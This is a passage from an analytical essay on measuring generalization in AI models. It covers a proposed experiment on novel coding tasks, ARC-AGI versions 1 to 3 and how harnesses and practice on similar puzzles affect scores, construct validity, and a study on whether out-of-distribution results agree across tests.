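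A panel of engineers writes 400 tasks that have a close published precedent and 400 that don't. A task counts as unprecedented if three other engineers search for a day and find no published program that at least two of them consider similar in its main design. The panel tries out the tasks on another group of engineers and adjusts the two sets until people succeed equally often on both. Then a named model, whose training data end before the panel starts work, gets one attempt at each task. It may use a code editor but not the internet, and its program counts as working if it passes tests written beforehand.

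Howard's version of the claim is that the model's success rate will be at least 20 percentage points lower on the unprecedented tasks than on the familiar ones. His opponents' version is that it will be at most 5 points lower. With 400 tasks in each set, the 95% interval for the difference is never more than 14 points wide. The two claims are 15 points apart, so every possible result will refute at least one of them:

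| Familiar tasks solved | Unprecedented tasks solved | 95% interval for the drop | Claim refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 (80%) | 292 (73%) | 1 to 13 points | Howard's |
| 320 (80%) | 272 (68%) | 6 to 18 points | both |
| 320 (80%) | 220 (55%) | 19 to 31 points | his opponents' |

The two sides should also agree to discard the experiment if the model solves fewer than half or more than nine-tenths of the familiar tasks. Tasks that are much too hard or too easy would hide a real difference.

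Either side could still dispute the result. If Howard lost, he could say that truly original design is something else, but he would then have to define it in a new claim. If his opponents lost, they could say that the model had lacked background about what the user needed. The engineers' results weaken that objection, because people managed the unprecedented tasks with the same instructions. The experiment would be expensive, and its result would hold for only one model and one kind of work, but we would learn more from it than from another list of impressive programs or silly mistakes.

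### ARC-AGI from version 1 to version 3

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are a good case to apply the criteria to because developers have been trying to beat them since 2019. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes how the test has changed over three versions. All three assume only basic knowledge and keep some tasks private. Version 2 has the same coloured grids as version 1, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning. Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

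| | Version 1 (2019) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | the same, with more steps | work out and win an unfamiliar game |
| Human time | about 30 seconds a puzzle | about 5 minutes a puzzle | about 8 minutes for a successful attempt at a game |
| AI scores | 20% in 2020, 53.5% in 2024 | 24% to 54% in 2025 | 0.5% at launch, 62.7% or 99.9% six months later |

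Scores rose faster with each version. The 20% came from a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and the 53.5% from a competition in which entrants trained their networks further during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% on another private set of version 1 puzzles.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that on version 2, the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, the commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions scored 54% at $30 a task. On version 3, the best score at launch was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% before GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September 2026.

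Version 3 scores depend on both winning and the number of actions taken. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level, and a model that takes 100 gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model wins slowly, although at launch the models mostly didn't win at all.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person doesn't finish every game, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average tester scored 48%. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. The foundation also sent games back to their designers if fewer than two people could finish them,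 so the test can't include games that are easy for machines and nearly impossible for people.

Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they won. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one test set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The prediction was specific enough for one model's results to refute it.

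### The software around the model

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Each published score is the highest of the six, which makes a large difference in the Standard harness and little in the Provider Adapter.

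OpenAI had pointed out the effect in July. The official harness then discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed a similar effect.

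Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they come from different harnesses, so a claim about its performance must name the harness. "Astra will score at least 80% on the private games" is false with the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7%, and true with the Provider Adapter, where it scored 99.9%. Comparisons between models must also use the same harness. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

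At the launch of version 3, the foundation said official scores would not involve a harness, because it didn't want to credit the model with people's cleverness about the games. In its own trials, a harness that researchers had built using three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on yet another. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about ARC-AGI-3, so it doesn't raise that worry. The foundation now reports both scores and labels them, so readers can check whichever claim they care about.

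### A beaten test and a test that developers learned

The foundation believes developers' training has undermined versions 1 and 2. A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a new puzzle is rarely very different from one the model has practised. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

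This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, which has been public since 2019, though it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice. Such exposure makes the test less severe in Mayo's sense, because a model that has practised heavily might now pass even if it can handle little else.

For version 3, the foundation made 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are deliberately harder than the public games and different from them. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and 55 for its competition. Keeping these games private prevents developers from preparing for particular ones, but not from training a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, which the foundation calls domain-specific overfitting. The foundation wants to report only systems that haven't been trained this way, but an outsider can't tell from the score whether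 a system has. The foundation also acknowledges a small risk of leaks, because commercial models receive their 55 games through their developers' servers.

Even if OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each private game, since no stored list of moves would win a game it had never met. Training on similar games therefore doesn't rule out generalization, but how far the ability extends remains an open question. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, praises Astra's "ability to navigate and solve novel environments". The score supports this for small grid games with fixed rules and a definite way to win, but it is little evidence about other kinds of environments. ARC Prize notes that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general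 intelligence).

The number of games also limits the conclusion. If we treat the 55 games as a random sample of those the foundation's designers might have made, the margin of error around 62.7% could be as large as 13 points either way. The sample gives no margin of error for games by other designers, because it includes none of them.

An examiner could learn more by asking designers with no connection to ARC to invent games in a different format, such as text or moving shapes without a grid. The examiner would then give Astra the games that people find as hard as ARC-AGI-3, using the same harness. A score much lower than Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 would suggest that its ability is tied to ARC's format, while a similar score would count against the charge that OpenAI had merely trained it for the test.

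Critics could also complain that the foundation makes a new version whenever models catch up. The foundation openly describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as a moving target that calls for new versions. Making new versions is a reasonable way to find out what models still can't do. But no score on any one version can refute the claim that some gap remains, because the next version might reveal another gap. A claim about a particular version can be refuted. For example, the claim that frontier models score below 1% on version 3 was out of date within months.

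### Whether a test measures what it is named for

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made the idea prominent in 1955. Psychologists needed it because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and check a questionnaire against it. Generalization and reasoning can't be observed directly either. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that many lacked a clear and agreed definition of what they were measuring. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare the models' results.

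A test can measure something besides the intended ability even if every question is new and the sample is huge. A set of word problems in English measures reading as well as arithmetic, so a child who has just moved from Japan may fail it despite being able to add. An examiner can check this by giving the same child the sums in digits. If two tests have only the intended ability in common and their results agree, that is evidence that both measure it.

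The dispute about harnesses is partly about construct validity. If ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a model discovers rules, a harness that discards the model's discoveries adds an unrelated obstacle, like making a human player forget each move. If the test is also meant to measure memory, it is appropriate for the Standard harness to leave the model to manage its own notes. The foundation's descriptions differ on this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, includes memory among the capabilities that version 3 would require, but the later paper omits it from its four components of intelligence (exploration, modelling, setting goals, and planning and execution). Until the foundation settles this, a score of 62.7% could come from a model that is nearly perfect at discovering rules but mediocre at taking notes.

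### Whether success on one test predicts success on another

If "out-of-distribution generalization" is a single ability, a model that does well on one out-of-distribution test should tend to do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, and fine-tuned each on a few dozen examples (at most 128) from one dataset. During training, they repeatedly measured the model's accuracy on new examples from that dataset and on seven other datasets.

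A model that is learning the task tends to improve on every test at once, so comparing the scores directly would be misleading. Boglioni and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of progress on the original dataset. Suppose that when a model scores 80% on that dataset, it typically scores 65% on each of two other tests, A and B. If at one point in training it scores 80% on the original dataset, 70% on A and 68% on B, it is 5 points above the expected score on A and 3 points above it on B. The partial correlation is the correlation between these differences from the expected scores over the whole of training. It is positive if a model that does better than expected on A also tends to do better than expected on B, and negative if it tends to do worse than expected on B.

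The partial correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations didn't get stronger in larger models. The scores themselves also show that a single test can mislead. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, the largest OPT model got 76.8% on a test based on science exam questions, and the largest OLMo2 model got 60.7%. On a test with pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, OPT got 49.7%, no better than guessing, and OLMo2 got 69.6%.

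The method has some weaknesses. Many of the scores were close to the 50% that guessing gives, where most of the variation is noise that would hide a real connection between two tests. A model also changes little between neighbouring measurements, so a training run provides fewer independent data points than it seems, and chance can produce a strong positive or negative correlation. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task and no model above roughly 30 billion parameters, and that they couldn't rule out that the test data had appeared in the models' training data.

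Removing the effect of performance on the original dataset also changes the question. Someone choosing between two models wants to know whether the one that does better on familiar cases will also do better on unfamiliar ones, and it may well do so even if the surpluses are unrelated. The study is more relevant to a researcher who concludes from a high score on one shifted test that the model has learned the task in a way that will carry over to other shifts. That conclusion requires results from several tests with different kinds of shift. Even then, "OPT generalizes better than OLMo2" would be true on the science questions and false on the reworded sentences, so anyone who makes the claim has to say which cases count and how much weight each kind gets.
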